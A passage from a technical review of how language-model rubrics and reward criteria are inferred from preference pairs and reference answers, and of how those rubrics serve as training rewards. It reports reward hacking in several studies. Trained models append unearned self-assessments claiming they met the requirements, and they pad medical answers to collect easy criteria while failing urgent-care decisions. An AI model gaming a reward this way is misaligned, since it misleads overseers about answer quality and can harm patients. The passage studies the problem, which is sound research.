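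R-AIRL's labels also make it unclear whether the critic was necessary for training. Fanconi and colleagues describe their method as free of verifiers, but checking whether a learner reaches the expert's final answer is nearly the same as using a verifier, provided the expert is right. When they trained the models directly on a reward for correct final answers, the models were more accurate than with R-AIRL in all nine combinations. The critic's main advantage is that it can score new solutions when no answer is available, as it does in reranking.

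This kind of label is harder to obtain for writing, because two summaries of a paper have no final answer to compare. The newsletter's editor would have to decide what counts as agreement. If the editor made the obvious choice and required both summaries to state the same finding, the editor would be supplying the criterion that the critic was supposed to infer.

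## Writing rubrics from pairs of better and worse answers

Preference pairs give a learner more information than expert answers alone, because each pair includes a rejected answer. Most reward models for language models learn from such pairs, but the criteria they learn are implicit in their parameters. Since 2024, researchers have tried to use preference pairs to write criteria that people can read.

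### Slight preferences that become large rewards

Suppose people who compare two equally good answers choose the longer one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer answer's reward is then higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. People may not notice this preference, but a model trained to maximise the reward can gain the extra 0.41 by writing longer answers. A slight preference for bullet points or flattery would have the same effect.

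A reward model can have this problem and still do well on ordinary held-out pairs. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter reward model chose the better answer in 93.8% of pairs from RewardBench, a standard test. It scored 67.3% on RM-Bench, which penalises reward models that style can sway, and 53.2% on programming questions, where guessing would give 50%. RM-Bench may also be harder in other ways, so style may not explain the whole drop.

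Evidence from models trained on a reward model's verdicts is easy to misread. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* that Skywork, a leading reward model, encourages long-winded answers. A small model trained on Skywork's verdicts won 55.1% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test judged by a language model, but only 50.3% after a statistical adjustment for style. Before that training, the adjustment lowered the same model's win rate even more, from 51.3% to 42.8%. The training therefore raised the win rate by 3.8 points without the adjustment and 7.5 points with it, so the adjustment makes Skywork look better rather than worse.

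A model trained on Xie and colleagues' rubric rose from 54.2% to 57.0% with the adjustment. But Xie and colleagues took the other models' figures from an earlier paper. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, measured the same untrained model at 52.9% before the adjustment and 53.1% after it. A ten-point gap between two measurements of one model suggests that the tests differed, so the rubric's apparent advantage over Skywork may not be real.

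Liu and Wang found a clearer case of answers that score well with the judge without being better. They trained a model on the verdicts of Rubric-ARM, a reward model that writes criteria and then compares two answers. The trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose by 9.1 points, but by only 2.5 after adjusting for style. Its success rate on a test of following instructions exactly fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. After training, 133 of 541 answers ended with a summary or self-assessment, up from 10, and 56 of these included a claim that the answer met the requirements, up from 1. Rubric-ARM's judge could check such a claim only by reading the answer, so the model apparently learned that making the claim was enough. Written criteria therefore do not remove surface bias by themselves.

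### Principles that explain the labels

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to turn preference pairs into readable criteria. Developers sometimes train a language model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. This method instead infers the principles from the preferences. A language model looks at each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice. The method then groups similar principles, tests them on the pairs and keeps those that reproduce the choices.

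In the newsletter example, one pair might suggest the principle "prefer the summary that states the main finding", and another might suggest "prefer the summary closer to 60 words". Either principle might reproduce every label. The same ambiguity can arise with a reward model, but the editor can read written principles and cross out the second one.

Xie and colleagues complain that this approach often leaves principles unverified and fragmented. Their own method, also known as Auto-Rubric, tests each criterion while writing it:

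1. Show a language model the task, the two answers and the label, and ask for criteria that explain why one answer is better.
2. Have a judge compare the two answers using these criteria.
3. If the judge picks the wrong answer, revise the criteria and test them again, up to ten times.

Suppose the first draft of the criterion is "is clearly written", and the judge picks a fluent summary that omits the finding. The revised criterion might be "states what the researchers found", which leads the judge to pick the summary the editor chose.

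On pairs that people had labelled, repeated revision raised the share of successful criteria from 86.1% to 95.8%. On pairs that GPT-4 had labelled, the share reached 99.2%. These rates are less impressive than they look, because the language model is given the choice it has to justify. It would probably find plausible criteria for many of the pairs even if someone secretly swapped their labels. A criterion that passes the test can explain a choice without being the reason for it.

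### Choosing a small, varied set

Criteria from different pairs overlap, so the next step is to choose a small set that covers many different ideas. Xie and colleagues convert each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the coding rate of a set:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n)).

The columns of E are the embeddings, n is the number of criteria and ε is a tolerance, which they set to 0.5. EᵀE contains the similarity between every two criteria, and I is the identity matrix. The determinant, det, is larger when the embeddings point in different directions. If every embedding has length 1, the coding rate works out as follows:

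| Set of criteria | Coding rate |
|---|---|
| "States the main finding" | 0.80 |
| The same, plus an unrelated criterion | 1.10 |
| The same, plus a close paraphrase (similarity 0.9) | 0.88 |
| The same, plus an exact copy | 0.80 |
| "States the main finding", an unrelated criterion and a copy of the first | 1.07 |

The algorithm repeatedly adds whichever criterion raises the coding rate most. Because the formula divides by n, a redundant criterion can lower the rate, as in the last row. The method processes pairs in batches of ten and stops after two consecutive batches in which new criteria add almost nothing. On the human-labelled data, it stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, which it then organised under five headings. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, this selection scored 82.27% on RewardBench2, a harder successor to RewardBench, compared with 79.11% for a random selection.

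Xie and colleagues conclude that a compact set of criteria governs human preferences. But the coding rate measures whether a criterion is different, not whether it is right. "Mentions a colour" could raise it as much as "states the main finding". The same language model also wrote all the criteria, so the early stop may partly reflect that model's small vocabulary for describing good answers.

### Coverage and precision

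Two further measures of a criterion's usefulness are coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of pairs in which the criterion favours one answer rather than giving a tie. Precision is the share of those decisions that match the label. If a criterion decides 120 of 200 pairs and gets 90 right, its coverage is 60% and its precision is 75%. If a coin toss settles the other 80 pairs, the expected total is 90 + 40 = 130 correct, or 65%. So a criterion with high precision can do little by itself if it rarely applies.

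For each of the five headings, Xie and colleagues also measured how far accuracy fell when they removed it from the rubric:

| Heading | Coverage | Precision | Loss of accuracy if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy and consistency | 91.9% | 62.8% | 4.4 points |
| Compliance with requirements | 85.9% | 59.2% | 3.7 points |
| Clarity and structured presentation | 97.9% | 65.1% | 7.1 points |
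| Comprehensive and coherent coverage | 97.2% | 65.9% | 4.8 points |
| Narrative and context fidelity | 71.9% | 68.2% | 3.7 points |

Clarity and structure are the most influential part of the rubric. The checks in this part include concise wording and a warning against excessive formatting, but also the use of headings, numbered steps or bullets, so they may partly restate a preference for how answers look.

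The figure for factual accuracy is odd in another way, because the judge found one answer more accurate in 92% of pairs, even though many pairs must be about equally accurate. Its overall impression of the answers probably influenced its verdict on accuracy.

### Seventy pairs against 26 million

The main result compares several ways of guiding one judge, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The last row shows a Skywork reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million preference pairs.

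| Method | RewardBench2 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a rubric | 74.37% | 81.84% |
| Judge with five example pairs | 72.57% | 79.32% |
| Judge with a hand-written prompt from Arena-Hard | 78.93% | 82.25% |
| Judge with Inverse Constitutional AI | 79.73% | 84.45% |
| Judge with Auto-Rubric, from 70 pairs | 80.91% | 84.60% |
| Trained reward model, from 26 million pairs | 78.20% | 81.98% |

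The judge did better with 70 pairs than a reward model did with 26 million, but its earlier training had already taught it a great deal about good answers, and a larger model with 32 billion parameters wrote the rubric. On RewardBench2, the judge also reasoned about each comparison and voted ten times, whereas a reward model scores each answer once. Another Skywork model of similar size, based on Llama, scored 86.50%.

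A fairer comparison is with the same judge given other instructions. Without a rubric, the judge scored 6.5 points lower even though it also voted ten times, so the difference reflects the rubric. But the hand-written prompt, which used none of the 70 pairs, recovered 4.6 of those points. Auto-Rubric beat Inverse Constitutional AI by only 0.15 points on average across the four tests, about as much as repeated runs with different pairs could differ by chance. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, Inverse Constitutional AI did better than Auto-Rubric.

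### New information or a reminder

These results raise the question of whether the rubric gives the judge new information or only prompts it to consider things it can already assess.

Most of the evidence suggests that the rubric prompts the judge to use knowledge it already has. The five headings contain no mathematics, yet the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on mathematics in RM-Bench rose by 2.6 points with the rubric. In one case, the heading on factual accuracy led the judge to criticise an answer for rounding too early. The rubric does not mention rounding, so that knowledge must have come from the judge. Rubrics from human labels and from GPT-4's labels also gave Qwen3-8B nearly the same average accuracy, 84.60% and 84.42%. If the pairs were teaching the judge a particular standard, the source of the labels should have made more difference.

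A rubric helps only a judge that is already capable of applying its criteria. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker judge, improved from 43.8% to just 45.4% on RewardBench2. On the hard chat pairs in RM-Bench, the 32-billion-parameter judge chose the better answer only 37.0% of the time without a rubric. That is worse than guessing, so something about the worse answers must have biased the judge toward them. The rubric raised its accuracy to 50.9%, which removed the bias but left the judge only about as accurate as guessing.

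The labels still helped, mainly on RM-Bench. When Xie and colleagues revised the criteria without checking them against the labels, the 32-billion-parameter judge's score on RM-Bench fell from 88.11% to 85.79%, about the same as with no rubric. Its score on RewardBench2 fell only from 82.27% to 81.98%.

Benchmarks of general chat mostly measure qualities that are already common in a language model's training data. Unusual standards would better test whether a rubric can be learned from the pairs. For example, the newsletter editor might always want the number of participants before the finding, and a judge is unlikely to apply this standard without the pairs.

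### Bad rubrics and difficult pairs

A rubric can also make a judge less accurate. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write criteria after reading only the task. Its accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with one. When it also read eight sample answers before writing the criteria, its accuracy was 66.8%. But on a collection of human votes between chatbots, it scored 64.7% with criteria written this way and 67.1% without a rubric.

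Their remedy is to keep splitting criteria that are too broad. If more than two of the eight sample answers satisfy a criterion, a language model divides it into narrower ones. The method also discards criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's, and reduces the weight of criteria that tend to agree with each other. This raised accuracy to 73.3% on JudgeBench and 73.7% on the human votes.

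Here the rubric may contain new information. Half of the sample answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and JudgeBench includes mathematics and programming, so criteria based on Gemini's solutions could help GPT-4o recognize a correct answer. However, the filter would pass a stylistic habit as easily as a real strength if the habit is more common in the stronger model.

C2 instead lets the verifier, the model that judges the answers, reject misleading rubrics. This should limit the damage from bad criteria, but only if the verifier can detect them.

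Auto-Rubric uses one fixed rubric for every task, whereas *OpenRubrics* (2025) trains a model to write a new rubric for each one. A teacher model first compares the preferred and rejected answers and proposes criteria that separate them. A smaller model then learns to predict these criteria from the task alone, so it can write a rubric before any answers exist. Xie and colleagues report that OpenRubrics was trained on 35,700 pairs and has no explicit way to remove redundant criteria. *CDRRM* (2026) also derives its criteria by comparing preferred and rejected answers.

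Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, focus on the pairs that are hardest to tell apart. They argue that language models write rubrics that describe good answers in general, with criteria such as clarity that both answers in a difficult pair may satisfy. Their method, SVR, collects criteria from many pairs and learns which ones to use for each task and how to weight them.

For each criterion, a judge says whether each answer passes and which is better. A difference in passing counts for 1 and the judge's preference for another 0.25. Suppose "states the main finding" has a weight of 1.5 and "is easy to read" has a weight of 0.5. Summary A passes the first criterion, B fails it, and the judge prefers A. Both pass the second, but B is slightly better. The margin in favour of A is

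1.5 × 1.25 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.75.

Training adjusts the weights with the same formula used for ordinary reward models. In that formula, a margin of 1.75 means an 85% chance that people prefer A. SVR is therefore a reward model whose features are written criteria. It resembles Abbeel and Ng's method for driving, which also weighted a list of features, except that in SVR a language model proposes the list.

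After each round of training, SVR finds the pairs it still gets wrong or only narrowly right. For each one, a language model writes another answer that is plausible but worse than the preferred one, and SVR derives new criteria from the contrast. This is a sensible way to find cases that distinguish competing standards, much like showing the editor a 60-word summary without a finding. But these extra answers are worse by the language model's judgment, so the new criteria may reflect its standard instead of people's.

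Sun and colleagues tested SVR on RubricBench, a set of pairs whose surface cues often mislead judges. Every rubric in this comparison guided the same judge:

| Rubric | All pairs | Safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the judge itself | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| SVR | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| Written by people | 83.1% | 92.5% |

SVR was almost as accurate as the human rubrics overall, though not on safety, but it may have used different criteria. The error rates were 17.2% and 16.9%, so if the two never made the same mistake, they would disagree on about 34% of the pairs. Even if they favored the same answer in every pair, they could have done so using different criteria.

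### Separating answers without the experts' reasons

Liu and Wang, who also worked on *OpenRubrics*, measured how well rubrics match the reasons experts give. They point out that criteria drawn from comparing two answers can miss requirements that both answers meet or both fail.

Their system, ReVeR, therefore writes its criteria from the task alone. It divides them into hard rules, which an answer either meets or fails, and principles, which are scored from 0 to 100. The answer that meets more hard rules always ranks higher, and principles only break ties. A judge scores each answer separately and can run a short program to check things like word counts.

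A larger model provided examples of writing and applying such rubrics. It did not see the preference label, and it judged the two answers in separate sessions. Liu and Wang kept the 73% of examples in which its scores agreed with the label, and trained two 4-billion-parameter models on them, one to write rubrics and one to judge.

In a second stage, they trained the rubric writer by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if its rubric led the judge to score the preferred answer higher and 0 otherwise. To measure the effect on the criteria, they compared the rubrics with those in RubricBench, which experts had written for each task without basing them on particular answers. They used a program to match criteria that had the same meaning. The F1 score in the table combines the share of expert criteria that the rubric covers with the share of the rubric's criteria that match an expert's.

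| Measure | Before the second stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Match with expert criteria, chat (F1) | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| Match with expert criteria, following instructions (F1) | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Correct choices on the same chat tasks | 52.7% | 52.3% |
| Correct choices on the same instruction tasks | 61.0% | 62.1% |
| Correct choices, average of 11 tests | 68.1% | 69.1% |

The rubrics became slightly better on average at choosing between answers, but moved further from the experts' criteria. This happened because a tie earns no reward, so a requirement that both answers meet is useless to the rubric writer, however important it is. On the instruction tasks, the share of hard rules fell from 66.1% to 52.5%. Some of the lost criteria were plain requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. General principles replaced many of them, and a judge can nearly always find some difference between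 two answers on a general principle. In the chat rubrics, words like "accurately", "organized" and "engaging" became more common.

Part of the fall in F1 may not reflect a loss of meaning. The new criteria more often included examples in parentheses, and criteria with examples were less likely to match an expert's. The experts' lists are also not the only reasonable ones. But a change in wording would not explain why the rubrics contained fewer hard rules. Liu and Wang trained each model only once, so the one-point gain in accuracy is less certain than the larger change in the rubrics.

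Matching the experts' criteria still matters for some tasks. On the instruction tasks, rubrics from the second stage led to the correct choice in 37.0% of pairs when they covered none of the experts' criteria and in 72.0% when they covered three. Chat tasks showed no such pattern. This makes sense if instructions impose definite requirements, while two chat answers often differ in many ways that all favor the same answer.

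Chen and colleagues found a similar conflict in a judge that reads both answers, writes criteria, gives a verdict on each and then picks a winner. They compared its criteria and individual verdicts with ones derived from people's written comments:

| Training | Correct winner | Match with human criteria | Correct verdicts on matching criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked evaluations | 72.75% | 30.18% | 58.62% |
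| Then rewarding the correct winner | 74.93% | 27.43% | 54.28% |
| Then rewarding the winner and guiding the steps | 76.68% | 35.25% | 65.75% |

When training rewarded the judge only for its choice of winner, it could choose first and then adjust its verdicts on individual criteria to match. In the last row, Chen and colleagues made this harder by adding a second model that judged the answers on one criterion at a time, without seeing the judge's choice of winner. The judge received a higher reward when its individual verdicts agreed with this model's. High-quality rubrics also guided its choice of criteria during training. All three measures improved, so a judge's choices and reasons can improve together, though the labels on the pairs were not enough to produce both.

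### One criterion, several readings

Even when a rubric states the right reasons, the scores depend on how a judge applies it. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, asked five language models to write their own criteria and apply them to four collections of texts. Each model scored the texts twice, once with only the criteria and once with some scored examples as well. The two sets of scores agreed 41% to 92% of the time, and less than 70% of the time in 9 of the 20 combinations of model and collection. GPT-4o had the highest agreement, 92% on summaries of biomedical papers, but the correlation between its two sets of scores was only 0.53. It may have given most summaries much the same score, which would raise the agreement.

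The models also applied criteria that GPT-4o or Llama had written. Siro and colleagues measured consistency between models with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 0 when their scores are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly. For Llama's criteria on casual conversation, such as coherence and fluency, the correlation was between 0.73 and 0.81. For the biomedical summaries, it was below 0.2 for every criterion either model had written. On the accuracy criterion, it was 0.16 with GPT-4o's wording and 0.07 with Llama's.

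Models that all understand the word "accuracy" will still disagree about which summaries are accurate if they differ in what they know about medicine. The inferred standard therefore includes both the rubric and the particular judge applying it. The models in this experiment, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are now old, and newer ones may agree more often. Rubrics for general chat have also transferred better in other tests. The rubric that Qwen3-32B wrote for Xie and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench2 from 72.0% to 78.6%, although this accuracy measures only whether the judge picks the right winner.

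Judges can misapply even an exact criterion. In one of Liu and Wang's examples, the task was to recommend a college in a text that used the letter p at least 15 times. One answer contained 16 and the other 13. ReVeR and Rubric-ARM produced the same rule, but Rubric-ARM's judge, which could only read the answers, preferred the one with 13 in every trial. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a program and chose correctly every time. A program like this can't check whether a summary of a medical trial states its main finding.

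## Rubrics drawn from a model answer and used as a training reward

Deriving a rubric from preference pairs requires rejected answers as well as preferred ones. Often there is only a reference answer, such as an expert's reply to a medical question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn each reference answer into a rubric for its question, then trained another model to score well on these rubrics.

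Each criterion in a rubric is essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In the explicit version of the method, a judge checks every criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer satisfies:

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Here x is the question and y is the answer. Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Each w is the criterion's weight, which is 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between questions with different rubrics.

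One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 mEq (a unit of dose), but he should receive about 150 because correcting too quickly is risky.

The table applies five of the seven criteria, in shortened form, to two invented answers. One recommends the full 780 mEq and shows its working. The other says only to give about 150 mEq at first, to avoid overcorrecting.

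| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with working | Cautious dose, no working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Says that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Reward | | 2.0 / 3.7 = 0.54 | 1.7 / 3.7 = 0.46 |

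The first answer gets the higher reward even though it recommends more than five times the reference dose. A doctor would presumably reject it at once, but in a weighted sum, the points it earns on other criteria outweigh those it loses for the wrong dose.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried an implicit version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The judge can then treat the dose as decisive. The implicit version did best overall, so the paper's main results are evidence for rubrics but not for the formula.

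### How much the rubric adds

Gunjal and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. They compared the implicit version with training on an overall score that a judge gave without a rubric. In relative terms, the rubric raised performance by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written grading criteria, and by up to 7% on graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

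In a smaller experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the model trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| A judge's score for comparison with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
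| A rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge the reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. So the reference accounts for most of the improvement over a plain overall score. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method beat comparison with the reference by 0.3 points, which doesn't support their claim that even this method is significantly better.

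HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which may favour a model trained with rubrics. The gain was smaller on the multiple-choice questions, which are a more independent test.

The importance labels apparently contributed little. In a further comparison, removing them raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so the less important criteria were still useful.

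### What one reference leaves open

A reference answer is a single demonstration, which doesn't show which of its contents a good answer needs. In the bicarbonate example, "about 150 mEq" is an essential criterion. An answer that gave good reasons for a somewhat different cautious dose would lose as many points as one that recommended 780 mEq. The rubric also makes the reference's formula essential, although a doctor might reach a safe dose in another way.

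The language model that writes the rubric can also add requirements that the reference answer doesn't meet. One criterion requires the answer to use the patient's carbon dioxide and bicarbonate readings, but the reference answer mentions neither, so a strict judge using this rubric would mark the reference answer down.

Gunjal and colleagues told the rubric writer that the reference answer is ideal but not necessarily exhaustive. That is sensible advice, but with one example, the writer can use only its general knowledge to separate required contents from incidental ones. Like the 200-word summary in the newsletter example, a second good answer with a different dose or method would be better evidence of what is required.

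Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe such a rubric as a point estimate, a single guess where many rubrics are plausible, and interpret reward hacking as overfitting to that guess. In their framework, the reward can instead be an average over several sampled rubrics. Exploiting a flaw in one rubric would then earn less reward unless the others have the same flaw, which could easily happen if they all come from the same reference answer.

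### A reference made from the model's own attempts

*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) derives rubrics without an expert's answer. The model being trained writes eight answers to a question, and a frozen copy of it from before training combines them into a new answer. The copy then writes at least five yes-or-no criteria that describe the combined answer. GPT-4o checks the original eight answers against these criteria, and each answer's reward is the share of criteria it satisfies.

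A model can learn from a rubric based on its own work because combining several answers can bring together points that a single answer often omits. Suppose the model includes each of four important warnings in half of its answers, so an answer contains two on average. If each warning appears independently from one answer to the next, the chance that at least one of eight answers includes it is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%. The combined answer can therefore include all four, and the rubric can reward the model for giving them all at once. A warning that the model never gives will be missing from the rubric too, and a mistake that all eight answers share may become a criterion.

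Mathematics problems can be used to test whether combining answers helps. When a 4-billion-parameter model combined eight attempts into a new answer, the new answer was right 85% of the time, compared with 81% for the most common answer among the eight. When the model had only one attempt to work from, the new answer was right 80% of the time and the attempt itself 79%. The benefit therefore came mainly from comparing attempts rather than from trying again. On about 1% of problems, the combined answer was right even though every attempt was wrong.

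This training raised three small models' scores on HealthBench by up to 30% in relative terms. For two of the three, the self-written rubrics worked about as well as those written by physicians. However, GPT-4o judged the answers in both training and testing, so the standard was not entirely the model's own, and any bias in GPT-4o could have raised both the training and test scores. Progress also levelled off as the model's attempts became more alike, because the model could then learn less from the differences between them.

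### Contrasting stronger and weaker answers

A weaker answer can help a rubric writer focus on what the model being trained lacks. In *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares an answer from a stronger "teacher" model with one from the model about to be trained. It writes criteria for the question's explicit requirements and for content found only in the teacher's answer. It also notes what the two answers share, which may help it keep requirements that both meet. Liu and Wang found that training on preference pairs alone tends to lose such requirements.

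Zhang and colleagues tested this with a 32-billion-parameter model. Its score on difficult Arena-Hard prompts rose from 71.0 to 76.5 with the full method, but only to 71.1 when the rubrics came from the teacher's answer alone. The gain therefore required both the contrast and filtering out questions that were too easy or too hard for the model. With the contrast but without the filtering, the score was 69.7.

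They also rewrote the questions, because precise rubrics are hard to write for vague questions. One user had asked what testosterone level is safe for men. When a language model was prompted only to narrow this question, the new version was about the limit in a particular 2018 guideline. None of the six resulting criteria distinguished between the four sampled answers, so they gave the learner no useful feedback. When the rewriting drew on key points from several teachers' answers, the new question described an Olympic powerlifter with a high testosterone reading, and ten of its 13 criteria distinguished between the answers. Rewriting the question this way makes the standard easier to infer, but only for a narrower question than the one the user asked.

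To keep the teacher's stylistic habits from becoming criteria, Zhang and colleagues instruct the rubric writer to target substance instead of format.

### When no ideal answer exists

*When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) studies virtual try-on, in which a program creates a picture of a customer wearing a garment. Fabric can hang in different ways, so many pictures are acceptable. The paper argues that a rubric based on one picture would be either too generic or so specific that it penalised other good pictures.

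The comparison covers several rewards, none of which uses a reference picture of the result. The table shows the number of errors per picture, with major errors counting more. The program started from a photo of the garment, either lying flat or worn by someone else.

| Reward used in training | Garment lying flat | Garment worn by someone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Rubric | 5.60 | 5.53 |
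| Overall score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Written list of errors | 6.03 | 5.72 |
| Errors counted silently | 5.31 | 5.20 |

For pictures, a rubric written without a reference did worse than a simple overall score. In health, Gunjal and colleagues found that such a rubric beat an overall score by eight points. It may be easier for a language model to predict from a medical question what a good answer should contain than to anticipate the ways a picture can go wrong.

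Having the judge list the errors didn't help either. The judge might describe the same flaw differently each time, so nearly identical pictures could receive very different counts. The best reward came from telling the judge to count errors without listing them and to score five aspects of the picture, such as the garment's fit and the lighting.

The test somewhat favours silent error counting as a reward, because the test also counts errors. In a study of only 25 sets of pictures, the test picked people's favourite 60% of the time, twice as often as the other automatic measures. However, a rubric-based measure also ranked silent error counting above training on rubrics, so that lead doesn't depend entirely on the choice of test.

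### Higher scores and worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines what models learn when their training reward is a weighted sum of criteria. The researchers trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using medical questions and criteria from RubricHub, a public collection. In some runs, the judge checked each criterion separately and the reward was the sum of the points. In others, the models trained on the same questions with ProRubric, a method that combines the criteria into two to five broader requirements.

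The researchers then measured two things. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, which are similar in kind to the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training. These concern whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. A language model from a different family than the training judge did the scoring. The results for the smaller model are averages over three training runs:

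| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by more than half. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. Two judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

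Length alone doesn't explain the decline, since answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. The training data doesn't explain it either, since a model trained only to imitate RubricHub's example answers scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than before training.

The general problem is that a weighted sum gives each criterion a fixed value, whether or not the answer gets the most important thing right. If pᵢ is the probability that the learner satisfies criterion i, its expected reward is

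(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Raising p by a given amount adds the same reward per unit of weight for every criterion. The learner therefore gains reward most easily from criteria that are easy to meet, such as including a reminder to drink water, and can use them to offset the reward lost by a wrong decision about urgent care. This can happen even if the judge scores every criterion correctly, whereas a learner trained against a critic might gain reward by exploiting the critic's errors.

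The researchers could detect this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. Using the single-feature test this way takes far less work than training a model and finding the flaw afterwards.

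The collapse was worst in medicine. Appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing, and the researchers don't know why.

### Criteria that must hold together

Under ProRubric, an answer earns the weight of a broad requirement only if it satisfies all the criteria in it. Before training, a language model groups the criteria into these requirements and gives each one a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", which cancels the credit for that requirement if it applies to the answer. Recommending a needless, risky test had almost no effect on the weighted sum, but it lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8 points.

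In medicine, however, a single overall score based on the original criteria worked as well as ProRubric. This scoring method is essentially the implicit version that Gunjal and colleagues had found to be best. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the methods that left the criteria ungrouped or unedited recovered at most 3.2.

Neither approach solved the problem. With ProRubric, the smaller model's appropriateness was still 17 points below its starting level, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining gap mainly to the reward still adding up points across groups. But when the researchers merged everything into one requirement, leaving nothing to add up, appropriateness was almost the same, at 36.9, so the criteria themselves are probably part of the problem.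 Mahmoud and colleagues, who had reported a similar reversal earlier in 2026, blamed rubrics that omit important kinds of failure.

Grouping also has drawbacks. ProRubric did slightly worse than the weighted sum on a research test where broad coverage is desirable. Strict requirements can leave the learner with little feedback. With a single requirement, in about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers, every answer received the same reward, which gave the learner no information about which were better.

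An incidental criterion does more harm in a group than in a sum. If the bicarbonate rubric groups the formula, the dose and the reason for caution, the score for the answer with the full dose falls from 0.54 to 0.27, as it should. But the score for the cautious answer falls from 0.46 to 0, because that answer doesn't show the formula. Grouping works only if someone has first identified which parts of the reference are required.

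### Looking for defects before training

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to detect bad rubrics without training a model on them. They started with 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks and made 720 damaged versions, each with one of eight kinds of defect. The defects included deleted criteria, several criteria merged into one, and criteria that were easy to satisfy without doing the task well.

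They then measured 17 properties of each rubric, such as how many members of a panel considered each criterion essential. When half of a rubric's criteria were affected, a simple classifier identified the type of defect from these measurements 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the rubrics directly, gave the right diagnosis 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

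That comparison is uneven because the classifier used the changes between each damaged rubric and its clean original, while Claude saw only one version. Someone checking a new rubric wouldn't have a clean original either. The experiment shows that defects change a rubric in measurable ways, but it doesn't show that the classifier could diagnose a rubric without the original.

Aich and colleagues also looked for misplaced weights in the original rubrics, using a panel of five personas played by GPT-5.5. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could assess, the experts tended to give more weight to criteria that the panel considered less essential. The model, rather than the experts, may have misjudged which criteria matter.

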